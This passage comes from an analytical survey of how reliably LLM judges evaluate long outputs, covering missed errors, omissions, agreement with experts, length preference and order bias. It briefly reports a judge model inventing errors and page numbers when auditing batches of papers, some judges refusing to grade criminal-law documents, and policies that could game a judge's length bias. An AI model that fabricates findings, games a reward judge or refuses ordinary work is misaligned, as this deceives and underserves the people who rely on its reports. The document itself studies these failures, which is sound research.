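These rates are low partly because the researchers removed the easy errors, so they are not the share of all errors that judges catch. FLAWS also does not test the same error in papers of different lengths, but it gives better evidence about stopping early. DeepSeek and Grok did equally well on their first three passages, but DeepSeek found many more errors over its full list, which was usually about twice as long as Grok's. Grok may have missed some errors only because it stopped early. However, a longer list also gives a person more passages to check that may contain nothing wrong.

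The prompt also affects how many errors a judge catches. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. With an ordinary review prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors, and neither caught any that reversed the direction of a trend. A prompt that asked for verification raised the overall detection rate to 22.2%. The models and errors were the same, so the models were able to catch some of the errors they missed under the ordinary prompt.

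In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure. They planted misspellings, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in batches of three or seven papers, and only 4 of 144 in batches of eight. In the batches of eight, it also invented errors, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them.

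Length is unlikely to explain this collapse. Recall was 71% on the batch of seven papers, and adding one more paper should not reduce it to 3%. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open some of them and made up the results. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of failed fetches from the effect of too much text, and they ran each condition only once. Their result does show that a long, detailed list of faults does not prove that the judge read the work. A program could catch this failure by checking whether each quoted phrase appears in the document.

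A difference in recall between a short benchmark and a long one is also weak evidence about the effect of length, because the kind of error can evidently change recall a great deal. Parekh and colleagues cite two tests on long documents. In one, which used 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors. In the other, the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted in technical documents.

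### Errors of omission

Work can also be faulty because it leaves something out, as when a report never mentions the main risk or a program lacks a feature the user asked for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared omissions with false statements in clinical notes written from transcripts of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single fault. The faulty note left out a fact from the transcript in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

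The researchers tested eight judge designs, all built on the same GPT-family model. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it judged once or eight times. The researchers measured how often each design scored the faulty note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The eight designs reached 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Two of the designs, repeated with a Gemini model, reached 95% and 96% on added or altered facts and 55% and 68% on omissions.

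Fox and colleagues argue that a judge can check a false statement in the note against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. To notice an omission, the judge has to start from the transcript and look for each important fact in the note. Models show the same weakness outside medicine on AbsenceBench, a test Fox and colleagues cite, which gives them an original document and an edited copy. They identify insertions with an F1 of at least 86%, but their scores fall by an average of 56.9% when they have to identify omissions.

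In practice, a judge usually sees one note without a sound version to compare it with. On single notes, the design that did best on the paired test was close to useless, flagging 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of sound ones. Changing the wording, using more votes and automatically searching for better prompts did not produce a usable detector under the same settings. The judge had no extra reasoning and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so these results may understate what a judge could do with more computing time.

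Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure but allowed more reasoning flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Fox works at Composo, which uses a similar judge in its evaluations, so independent replication would be useful.

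People may not share this weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The study used a different task and different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A note on one consultation is typically hundreds of tokens long, so judges overlook omissions even in short work. Fox and colleagues did not vary the length, but long work could make the problem worse in two ways. It usually has to satisfy more requirements, and the policy might have neglected any of them. It also tends to repeat itself, and repetition can hide an omission. The best of the eight designs chose correctly 69% of the time when it compared sound notes with notes that had lost a fact completely, and 53% of the time when the fact was missing from its proper place but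 restated elsewhere in the note.

Omissions also limit how far splitting up the work can help. A judge that examines a translation one sentence at a time is never prompted about a sentence the translator left out, and Domhan and Zhu acknowledge that their method cannot penalise such omissions. To catch them, the judge would have to go through the source instead. For a clinical note the source is the transcript, but a loosely specified software project has no equivalent.

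## Whether judges agree with experts on whole long reports

A judge that grades a report usually has to weigh everything in it and return a single score. Unlike a test with planted errors, this task has no known answer, so researchers can check the score only against the opinions of experts who read the same report. Chen and colleagues found that outputs averaged 94 to 446 tokens in seven earlier benchmarks for judges, including MT-Bench and LLMBar, so high accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a judge can grade a 10,000-token report.

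### A benchmark of long outputs

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to fill this gap. It contains 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets, and the outputs to be judged average 9,250 tokens. Human annotators, most of them with relevant expertise, supplied the correct verdicts.

Two of the datasets consist of research reports by AI agents. For DeepResearch Bench, three experts scored each of 200 Chinese reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For RealDeepResearch, two annotators scored each of 640 Chinese and English reports on structure, presentation and bias, without checking every fact. In a third dataset, SurGE, two experts ranked four surveys on each of 41 computer-science topics, once for structure and once for content. People wrote one survey on each topic, and AI systems wrote the other three. The remaining datasets contain 263 pairs of creative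 texts, 316 chains of reasoning that end in a right or wrong answer, and 90 comparisons of clinical reviews, which eight annotators judged for insight.

The judges were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning. Each judged the outputs with a rubric, with a reference, with both, and with neither, which makes 32 combinations. Chen and colleagues converted any expert scores or rankings into preferences between pairs of outputs, then counted how often each judge agreed with the experts' preferences. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%.

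These figures are close to the 50% that guessing would score if every pair had a winner, partly because a judge that scores reports one at a time often gives two of them the same mark. Such a tie counts as an error unless the experts also tied. On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini without help matched the experts on only 35.4% of pairs, but its tau-b of 0.29 means that when it gave two reports different scores, it ordered them correctly more often than not. Huang and colleagues also count ties as errors in Long-form RewardBench, whose responses average about 3,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 69.0% of the time there when it chose among responses directly and 29.2% when it scored them separately.

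Experts also disagree with each other. On DeepResearch Bench their agreement was 68.4%, and the eight judges' agreement with them averaged 70.8% when the judges had a rubric. The two percentages may have been calculated differently, and the judges were compared with the average of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's opinion. Still, on this dataset a judge with a rubric seems to predict the experts' view about as well as another expert would.

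### Whether accuracy fell with length

To test whether length affects accuracy, Chen and colleagues ran four of the judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) without rubrics or references. They divided each dataset into quarters by length, using the average length of the two outputs when the judge compared a pair. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and the reasoning dataset. On DeepResearch Bench, all four judges were more accurate around the second quarter than in the first or last. Some judges were more accurate on longer creative texts, and the trend on clinical reviews varied by judge.

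The fall on SurGE probably has little to do with length. The judge ranks all four surveys on a topic together, so it reads the same text, about 115,000 tokens on average, whichever pair the researchers later examine. A pair's length mainly depends on who or what wrote the two surveys. Surveys from the simplest system average 2,156 tokens, the human ones 23,419, and those from the two more elaborate systems 42,429 and 47,028. The shortest pairs therefore tend to contain a human survey and one from the simplest system, while the longest contain two from the more elaborate systems, which are probably harder to tell apart at any length.

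On the reasoning dataset, judges may be less accurate on longer outputs because those outputs answer harder questions. A judge without the correct answer has to work out whether the final answer is right, and a problem that takes a long solution is usually harder for the judge too. Giving the eight judges the correct answer raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%, so much of their error came from not knowing it. The length analysis covers only judges without the correct answer. If accuracy also fell with length for judges who had it, that would be stronger evidence that length itself lowers accuracy.

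The fall in accuracy on RealDeepResearch is harder to explain away, but it could also come from the scoring. A judge that gives every long, polished report an 8 loses accuracy through ties, even if it never prefers the worse report. Chen and colleagues also count failed runs as errors. Some judges refused to grade documents on criminal law, and most of these refusals were in this dataset. They would create a false trend if those documents were longer than the rest. Other runs failed because the material did not fit in the context window. Length does cause those failures, but a larger window would fix them, and they don't show how well the judge assesses text it can read. Separate counts of ties, failures and wrong preferences in each quarter would show which of these caused the fall.

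The quarters also cover different lengths in each dataset. Half of the reasoning outputs are shorter than about 1,700 tokens, while half of the reports in DeepResearch Bench are longer than 9,600. A "long" output in one dataset can be shorter than a "short" one in another, so the analysis can't be used to find a length at which judges start to fail.

The datasets without a steady fall in accuracy are not good evidence that length is harmless, either. The 90 clinical comparisons leave only about 22 in each quarter, so chance alone would typically move a quarter's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Experts may also agree less about longer reports, which would lower a judge's measured accuracy even if it read them just as well. This analysis is much weaker evidence about length than Domhan and Zhu's translation experiment, which held the text constant.

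### What rubrics and references changed

The table shows the average accuracy of the eight judges on each task. There were no suitable references for creative writing.

| Task | Mean tokens per output | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 10,131 | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
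| SurGE, content | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Reasoning | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Clinical reviews | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

References helped most where the judge could compare one final answer with another. Rubrics helped most on research reports, but part of that gain probably came from breaking ties, because a judge that adds up marks for several criteria rarely gives two reports the same total. On DeepResearch Bench, a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.3% to 69.0%, but its tau-b rose only from 0.23 to 0.28. With no ties before or after, that accuracy gain would have raised tau by about 0.6.

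Rubrics made judges less accurate on the content of surveys and on clinical reviews. Chen and colleagues do not establish why, but the criteria may have directed the judges to features that mattered less to the experts than their own overall impression did.

Judges were sometimes much less accurate when given both a rubric and a reference than when given only one. When comparing the structure of SurGE surveys, GPT-5.2 was right on 71.5% of pairs with a rubric, 30.9% with a reference and 15.5% with both. Its tau-b with both was −0.03, whereas a judge that reliably preferred the wrong survey would have a tau-b near −1. GPT-5.2 must therefore have ordered about as many pairs correctly as incorrectly, so most of its errors were probably ties or failed runs. The four surveys already fill a prompt of 115,000 tokens, so extra material can easily cause such failures.

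### When language models supply the correct verdicts

Long-form RewardBench avoids the expense of expert annotation, but Chen and colleagues object that language models supplied most of its labels. For four of its five kinds of task, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the preferred response beat three others. The labels for the fifth kind, maths problems, come from checking the answers.

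The objection is that this makes the test circular. If both labelling models overrate long responses, the label will sometimes favour a long response over a better short one. The test then counts a judge with the same bias as right and a judge without it as wrong. The preferred responses are longer on average for every kind of task (3,208 tokens overall, against 2,741 for the rejected ones). Huang and colleagues reply that longer responses often contain more useful information. This is plausible, but only independent verdicts could show how much of the difference it explains.

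Helping to make the labels did not guarantee a model a high score against them. On the four tasks it had helped to label, GPT-4o chose the correct response only 46.5% to 59.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four responses. Choosing one response directly is evidently quite different from scoring each against written criteria.

The maths results do not have this problem, and they cover the longest responses in the benchmark, at about 6,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct solution in 90.2% of pairs and Claude Opus 4 in 80.1%. The reasoning outputs in LongJudgeBench are only half as long, yet judges without references averaged 54.9% on them. The judges and formats differ, but the LongJudgeBench items are also harder, because they come from a set built from cases on which strong models disagreed. Length evidently matters less here than how hard the answer is to check.

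### Other comparisons with experts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. The reviews came from people, plain language models and research agents. The plain models used about 8,100 tokens per request on average, so their reviews averaged no more than that. On 500 comparisons, Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts about overall usefulness 60.6% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time. The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, because the judge received only half a point whenever an expert called a tie or rejected both reviews. Qwen3-235B agreed with another judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.7% of the time, so the two appear to share some errors.

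The experts ranked the human reviews first among the ten sources, and Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings. For the nine AI systems alone, the ratings in the paper imply a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation that, like tau, runs from −1 to 1) of 0.97 between the judge's ranking and the experts'. Including the human reviews lowers it to 0.64 by the same calculation, and the paper itself reports a rank correlation of 0.467.

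A judge that undervalues human writing can still be useful for training, because training compares a policy's attempts with each other. But each reward depends on one verdict or a few, so random errors affect it more than they affect a ranking of systems, which averages hundreds of verdicts. And if the human reviews really are better, a policy that learned to write like their authors would lose reward.

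Stronger judges came closer to the experts' ranking, with correlations of 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rose to 0.952 and 0.976 when Zhao and colleagues gave the judges examples of expert verdicts on similar reviews and of research gaps experts had identified. But there were only ten sources to rank, so moving the human reviews to the top accounts for a large part of any improvement.

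Experts are a less reliable standard on narrower questions. They agreed only 55.6% of the time about which review supported its claims better, and Qwen3-235B agreed with them 55.4% of the time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) has a similar problem. It tested model judges on legal reasoning about European human-rights cases. Three model judges agreed with each other about comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (α was 0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the model judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment. That may be right, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

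Reports of high agreement also need some care. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), four judges assessed items in humanitarian situation reports, and all four matched at least 70% of the human labels. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash also reached 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One of the other judges matched 79.0% of the labels but had a kappa of only 0.59, because chance would produce agreement on about half of the items. *DeepSurvey* (2026) also uses kappa and reports that its judge agreed with human experts on AI-written surveys nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. The team that measured this agreement also used the judge to evaluate its own survey-writing system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

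Official examiners grade by a standard that no AI developer designed. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement tribunal. None passed the written part, which requires candidates to draft a legal judgment, and language-model grades for these drafts often differed from the examining committee's. With only three candidates, the study shows that such disagreement occurs but can't reliably establish how common it is.

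### Coverage mistaken for substance

Some of the judges' largest errors involve reports that cover a great deal without answering the question. Chen and colleagues describe a chemist who asked how to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The 12,000-token answer explained the commands of two simulation programs at length but included only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a communication method from Anthropic. The 14,000-token answer mostly described a different kind of streaming, and Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 while people gave it 5.37.

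These two cases show that a judge can give a nearly perfect score to a report that misses the point of the question. The researchers selected them to illustrate this fault, so the cases do not show how common it is. The gap in scores also does not by itself prove a bias towards coverage, because a judge that marks every report three points too high would still rank them correctly.

A judge can also be right about what a report covers and still produce an overall score that does not closely match experts' ratings. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents broad questions and checked each report against a hidden list of about 300 items, each used to test whether the report covered a particular relationship between two topics in Wikipedia. On 3,695 items from 12 reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts agreed closely with human-reviewed labels, with an average F1 of 0.893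 across the covered and uncovered items. Three experts then rated 72 reports for overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.597 with the share of items that the judge marked as covered.

The researchers raised this to 0.833 without changing any of the judge's verdicts. They arranged the items in a tree, with the main research directions at the top and more specific topics below, and calculated a breadth score for each item that has others beneath it:

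B = 0.6x + 0.4m

Here x is 1 if the report covers the item and 0 if it does not, and m is the average breadth score of the items directly beneath it. Suppose a topic has two subtopics. A report that covers the topic and one subtopic scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A report that covers both subtopics but not the topic itself scores 0.4, although both reports cover two of the three items. A separate depth score gives extra weight to the best-developed lines of research and less credit for details that lack the step connecting them to the rest. The final score is the square root of breadth times depth.

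This is encouraging for developers who want to split the judging of a long report into small questions, provided they also work out how to combine the answers. But each correlation compares only six reports, and the experts rated breadth and depth alongside overall quality, which may have drawn their attention to coverage. The items also do not penalise false statements elsewhere in a report, so training a policy on this score would do little to discourage them.

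## Preference for the longer answer and for an answer's place in the prompt

A longer report may be better because it contains more, so a judge that prefers it is not necessarily biased. Length preference is the extent to which a judge favors long outputs more than their quality warrants. To measure it, researchers need a standard of quality other than the judge's own, such as human verdicts or a known correct answer.

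Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use a simple formula. They divide pairs of answers into those where the longer answer is the right choice and those where the shorter one is, then compare the judge's accuracy on the two groups:

length preference = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 − 0, or +100 points. One that always picks the shorter answer scores −100. One that picks at random scores 0, so a score of 0 does not show that a judge is accurate. Overall accuracy can completely hide a preference for longer answers. If the longer answer is right in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that always picks it will be right 80% of the time.

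The formula still mixes length with content, because the pairs where the longer answer is right may simply be easier. One way to separate the two is regression, which fits an equation to a large number of verdicts:

log-odds that the judge picks A = βQ + γL

Here Q is how much higher experts rate A than B, and L is how much longer A is. The coefficient γ estimates how much length affects the judge's choice between two answers that experts rate equally. But two reports that both get 4 out of 5 can still differ in quality, and if the longer one is usually a little better, γ will overestimate the bias toward length.

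The other way is to change an answer's length without changing its content. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 by padding answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. Matched rewrites give tighter control than regression, but padding is artificial because real reports usually get longer by adding claims.

### The preference can run in either direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which are judges trained to give an answer a number instead of a written verdict. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, 100 times. For each problem, they took one right and one wrong solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the right solution at greater length with the same answer, which raised its average to 477 words, or roughly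 640 tokens. They checked whether each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, first using the original right solution and then the longer version.

| Reward model | Right answer concise | Right answer wordy | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
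| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The 2023 DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about equally long, but it usually picked the right solution once that solution was padded. The four newer models picked the right solution less often once it was padded. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% to little better than guessing because the right answer had become wordier. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to stop them from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

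These differences don't quite meet the formula's requirements, since the concise right answers were only slightly shorter than the wrong ones. A full test would also pad the wrong answers. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. A small model that has to explain every step at length may add a confusing or mistaken step, and a reward model should score that answer lower.

A reward model's apparent length preference also depends on the material. Skywork-Llama-8B gave padded maths solutions lower scores, but on RewardBench 2, which has many kinds of prompt, its scores tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.27). That correlation compares answers to different questions, whereas a judge used in training chooses among answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues examined 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts and found that the correlation between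 length and score within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. They warn that corrections fitted to all prompts together may therefore fail when a judge chooses among answers to one prompt.

Their own correction works inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, before scoring it. They averaged h over the wordy right answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then removed that component from every answer before the model scored it:

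h′ = h − (p · h)p

DeBERTa's difference shrank from +34.2 points to +0.8 and the AllenAI model's from −25.0 to −6.4, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, DeBERTa was then right about 46% of the time whether the answer was padded or not, so its preference for length had hidden its inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The correction requires access to the model's internal workings, so developers who rent a judge from another company can't use it. It may also need rebuilding for each kind of text, since Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction for the everyday prompts instead of reusing the one from maths. A direction learned from solutions of a few hundred words may not represent wordiness in a 30,000-token report.

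### Longer answers and more informative ones

Judges may also favour long answers because they contain more detail, whether or not the detail is true. Zou and colleagues studied this with models that judge answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, they divided pairs of answers by which was more informative, meaning which had more depth and relevant detail. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the better answer was more informative and 26.3% of the time when it was less informative, a gap of 59.0 points. Its length preference on the same pairs was 32.9 points.

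When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's gap narrowed to 44.6 points. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the remaining gap ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points. GPT-4o had also decided which answers were more informative, which might inflate its own result, but the other three judges showed the same pattern.

In one example, a user asks for the name of a park, which the photograph does not show. One answer says so, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, answers that the name cannot be determined. The judges generally made little use of the images. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark by only one percentage point.

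A static judge that cannot see a research report's sources is similarly limited. It can compare how much detail two reports contain but often cannot check whether the detail is true. Telling it to ignore length, or comparing only reports of equal length, would not fix this.

Reducing length preference does not always make a judge more accurate. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question about an image and then use its own answer as a reference when judging. Its length preference fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points, but its accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it now rejected true details that its own answer had left out. When GPT-4o instead corrected both candidate answers against the image and merged them into a reference, length preference fell less, to 20.3 points, but accuracy rose to 75.8%. In a timing test with a different judge, the extra step roughly doubled the time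 per comparison.

### Judges compared with people

People also often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, so *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often judges choose the longer answer than people do on the same pairs. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The answers averaged between 176 and 257 words, depending on which model wrote them. A person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, picking the better answer or calling a tie on each.

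The twelve judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten exceeded the human rate. The excess was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 3.7 for GPT-5, 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B. The two judges that fell below the human rate, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, often failed to return a usable verdict. Without them and a third judge with the same problem, the average excess is 6.5 points.

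The difference is clearer in pairs that a person labelled a tie. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so half the time if the answers were equal. But the 68.7% probably overstates the bias somewhat, because only one person labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it, and the longer answer may have been slightly better in some of the ties.

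When rating overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content varies with length here, so the gap may partly reflect the judges' preference for detail. The gap also varied by language, from 8.9 points in Norwegian and Spanish to −2.8 in Hindi, where people favoured the longer answer 77% of the time. A judge's measured bias therefore depends partly on the preferences of the people it is compared with.

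### Order bias and the swap test

Order bias is easier to isolate than length preference because an answer's place in the prompt has nothing to do with its quality. In the swap test, a judge compares the same two answers in both orders, and it contradicts itself if it picks the same place each time. If these contradictions favour one place more often than the other, that is evidence of order bias.

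Mikhailov and colleagues ran this test on all twelve judges. On average, a judge picked the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second answer in both orders in 4.2%. It gave the same verdict on the two answers both times in 64.8%. In most of the remaining comparisons, it must have called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

The surplus came mainly from the weaker judges. Qwen2.5-7B picked the first answer in both orders 45.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured neither position overall and kept its verdict in 87.4% of comparisons when the answers were swapped, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer. Qwen3-32B had almost no preference for either position, but it kept its verdict only 68.1% of the time, mostly because it switched between calling a tie and picking a winner. GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict about as often (67.0%), but it strongly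 favoured the first answer.

The human labels in this benchmark may have a similar problem. Leaving out ties, people preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. This could be order bias in people, or the stronger models' answers may have been labelled A more often. If it is order bias, judges that share it will agree with the human labels more than they should.

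Chen and colleagues tested judges on longer texts by swapping the order of the texts in each pair in two of their datasets. The creative texts averaged about 3,500 tokens each and the clinical reviews about 4,800. The judges had no rubric or reference. The table shows how often each judge picked the text in the same place in both orders.

| Judge | Creative writing | Clinical reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
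| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that picked at random and never called a tie would contradict itself half the time. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted themselves considerably more often than that on creative writing, and with 263 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5.2's rate of 55.6% on clinical reviews is compatible with guessing, because that dataset has only 90 pairs. Newer judges evidently still contradict themselves, and extended reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B.

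The table does not show that order bias grows with length. Five judges contradicted themselves more often on the longer clinical reviews, and three did so less often. The two datasets also differ in subject, and experts may find one harder to judge than the other. Comparisons with shorter benchmarks have the same problem. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders in 28.8% of *PRIMEAPE*'s comparisons, compared with 78.7% on creative writing. But *PRIMEAPE* explicitly let judges declare a tie, and many of its comparisons concerned safety or truthfulness.

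A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Kimi-K2.6 matched human preferences on 55.9% of the creative pairs, averaged over both orders. Each pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right, and these pairs contribute 5.3 points to its score. Assuming no ties or failed runs, Kimi-K2.6 was right on only about 57% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict twice. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o-mini is 55%, although it gave the same verdict in both orders far less often.

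### What judging in both orders repairs

The usual remedy for order bias is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree, so that neither answer benefits from its place. Contradictory verdicts become ties or count as half a win for each side. This works well for a leaderboard, where a model's score averages hundreds of comparisons. In training, however, a tie between two attempts provides no training signal.

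The lost comparisons are mostly the close ones. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score and adds one point to whichever comes first. If A is really two points better than B, A wins in both orders. If A is only half a point better, whichever answer comes first wins, so the two orders disagree and the result is a tie. Pairs of attempts by the same policy are likely to be close in quality, so training may lose more comparisons than one would expect from a benchmark of unequal models.

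Judging each pair in both orders takes a lot of computation when the outputs are long. Two 10,000-token reports take 20,000 tokens to read in one order and 40,000 in both. If a tenth of the verdicts are contradictory, as with Kimi-K2.6 on creative writing, each usable verdict takes about 45,000 tokens. At GPT-4o-mini's rate, it would take about 188,000. A judge can often reuse stored computation for text that two prompts share, but normally only if that text comes at the beginning. When the reports are swapped, it can reuse only the computation for the instructions before them.

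Controlling for order takes even more tokens when a judge ranks more than two outputs at once. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, and each of Chen and colleagues' sets of four surveys is about 115,000 tokens long, so reading a set in every order would take around 2.8 million tokens. Developers could instead use four orders (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB), which would take about 460,000 tokens. These orders put each survey in each position once and directly before each of the others once.

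Running each comparison once, in random order, takes less compute than judging it in both orders. Individual verdicts still depend on the order, but the advantage of coming first evens out over many comparisons, so order bias becomes random error. A policy in training cannot exploit this error because it cannot choose its place in the prompt, although it learns more slowly from the noisier rewards. It can still exploit the judge's preference for length by writing longer answers. Neither random order nor judging in both orders prevents this, because swapping the answers does not change their lengths.

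Scoring each answer separately removes order bias between answers, though it produces many ties. Position can still matter within the text the judge reads. Fein and colleagues gave reward models multiple-choice questions with four options and moved the correct option from first to last. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between the two positions on school maths, but by only 1.8 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. All four newer models favoured the first option over the last, while DeBERTa favoured the last.

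### Absolute length and the difference in length

Absolute length, which is how long the outputs are, is easy to confuse with length difference, which is how much longer one candidate is than the other. Two 20,000-token reports are long but have no length difference, while a 100-token answer and a 300-token one are both short but differ threefold. *PRIMEAPE*'s finding that judges favour an answer twice as long as its rival concerns length difference, so it does not imply that judges would be more biased between a 20,000-token report and a 22,000-token one. In Fein and colleagues' test, padding the right answer changed both quantities.

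Judges' preference for length would be worse on longer work if they respond to the number of extra tokens, since a report that is 10% longer than another may contain thousands more. If they respond to the ratio of lengths, the same 10% would matter as little for reports as for chat answers. *PRIMEAPE* cannot distinguish the two, because its answers are all fairly short and a high ratio usually means many extra words.

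Researchers could test the effect of absolute length by taking pairs of answers with a known difference in quality and lengthening both by the same factor. They could test order bias by placing both answers in the same long text and swapping their order at each of several text lengths. Chen and colleagues' swap results come from texts of a few thousand tokens and are not broken down by length, so they don't show whether order bias changes with length.

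A judge may contradict itself more often on longer texts when the order of the answers is swapped, even if its bias toward the first answer has not grown. If a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first, and the quality differences it detects are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, it contradicts itself on the quarter of pairs that differ by less than one point. If longer texts halve the differences it detects, they range from 0 to 2 points, and it contradicts itself on half the pairs, although the bonus is still one point.

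The length-preference formula behaves the same way. If the judge instead adds one point to the longer answer, it is always right when the longer answer is better. When the shorter answer is better, it is right on 75% of the short texts and 50% of the long ones. Its measured length preference therefore doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points, although the bonus is still one point. To find out whether the bias itself had grown, researchers would also have to measure how well the judge distinguishes answers of equal length, both for short texts and for long ones.

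## Whether judges favour their own work

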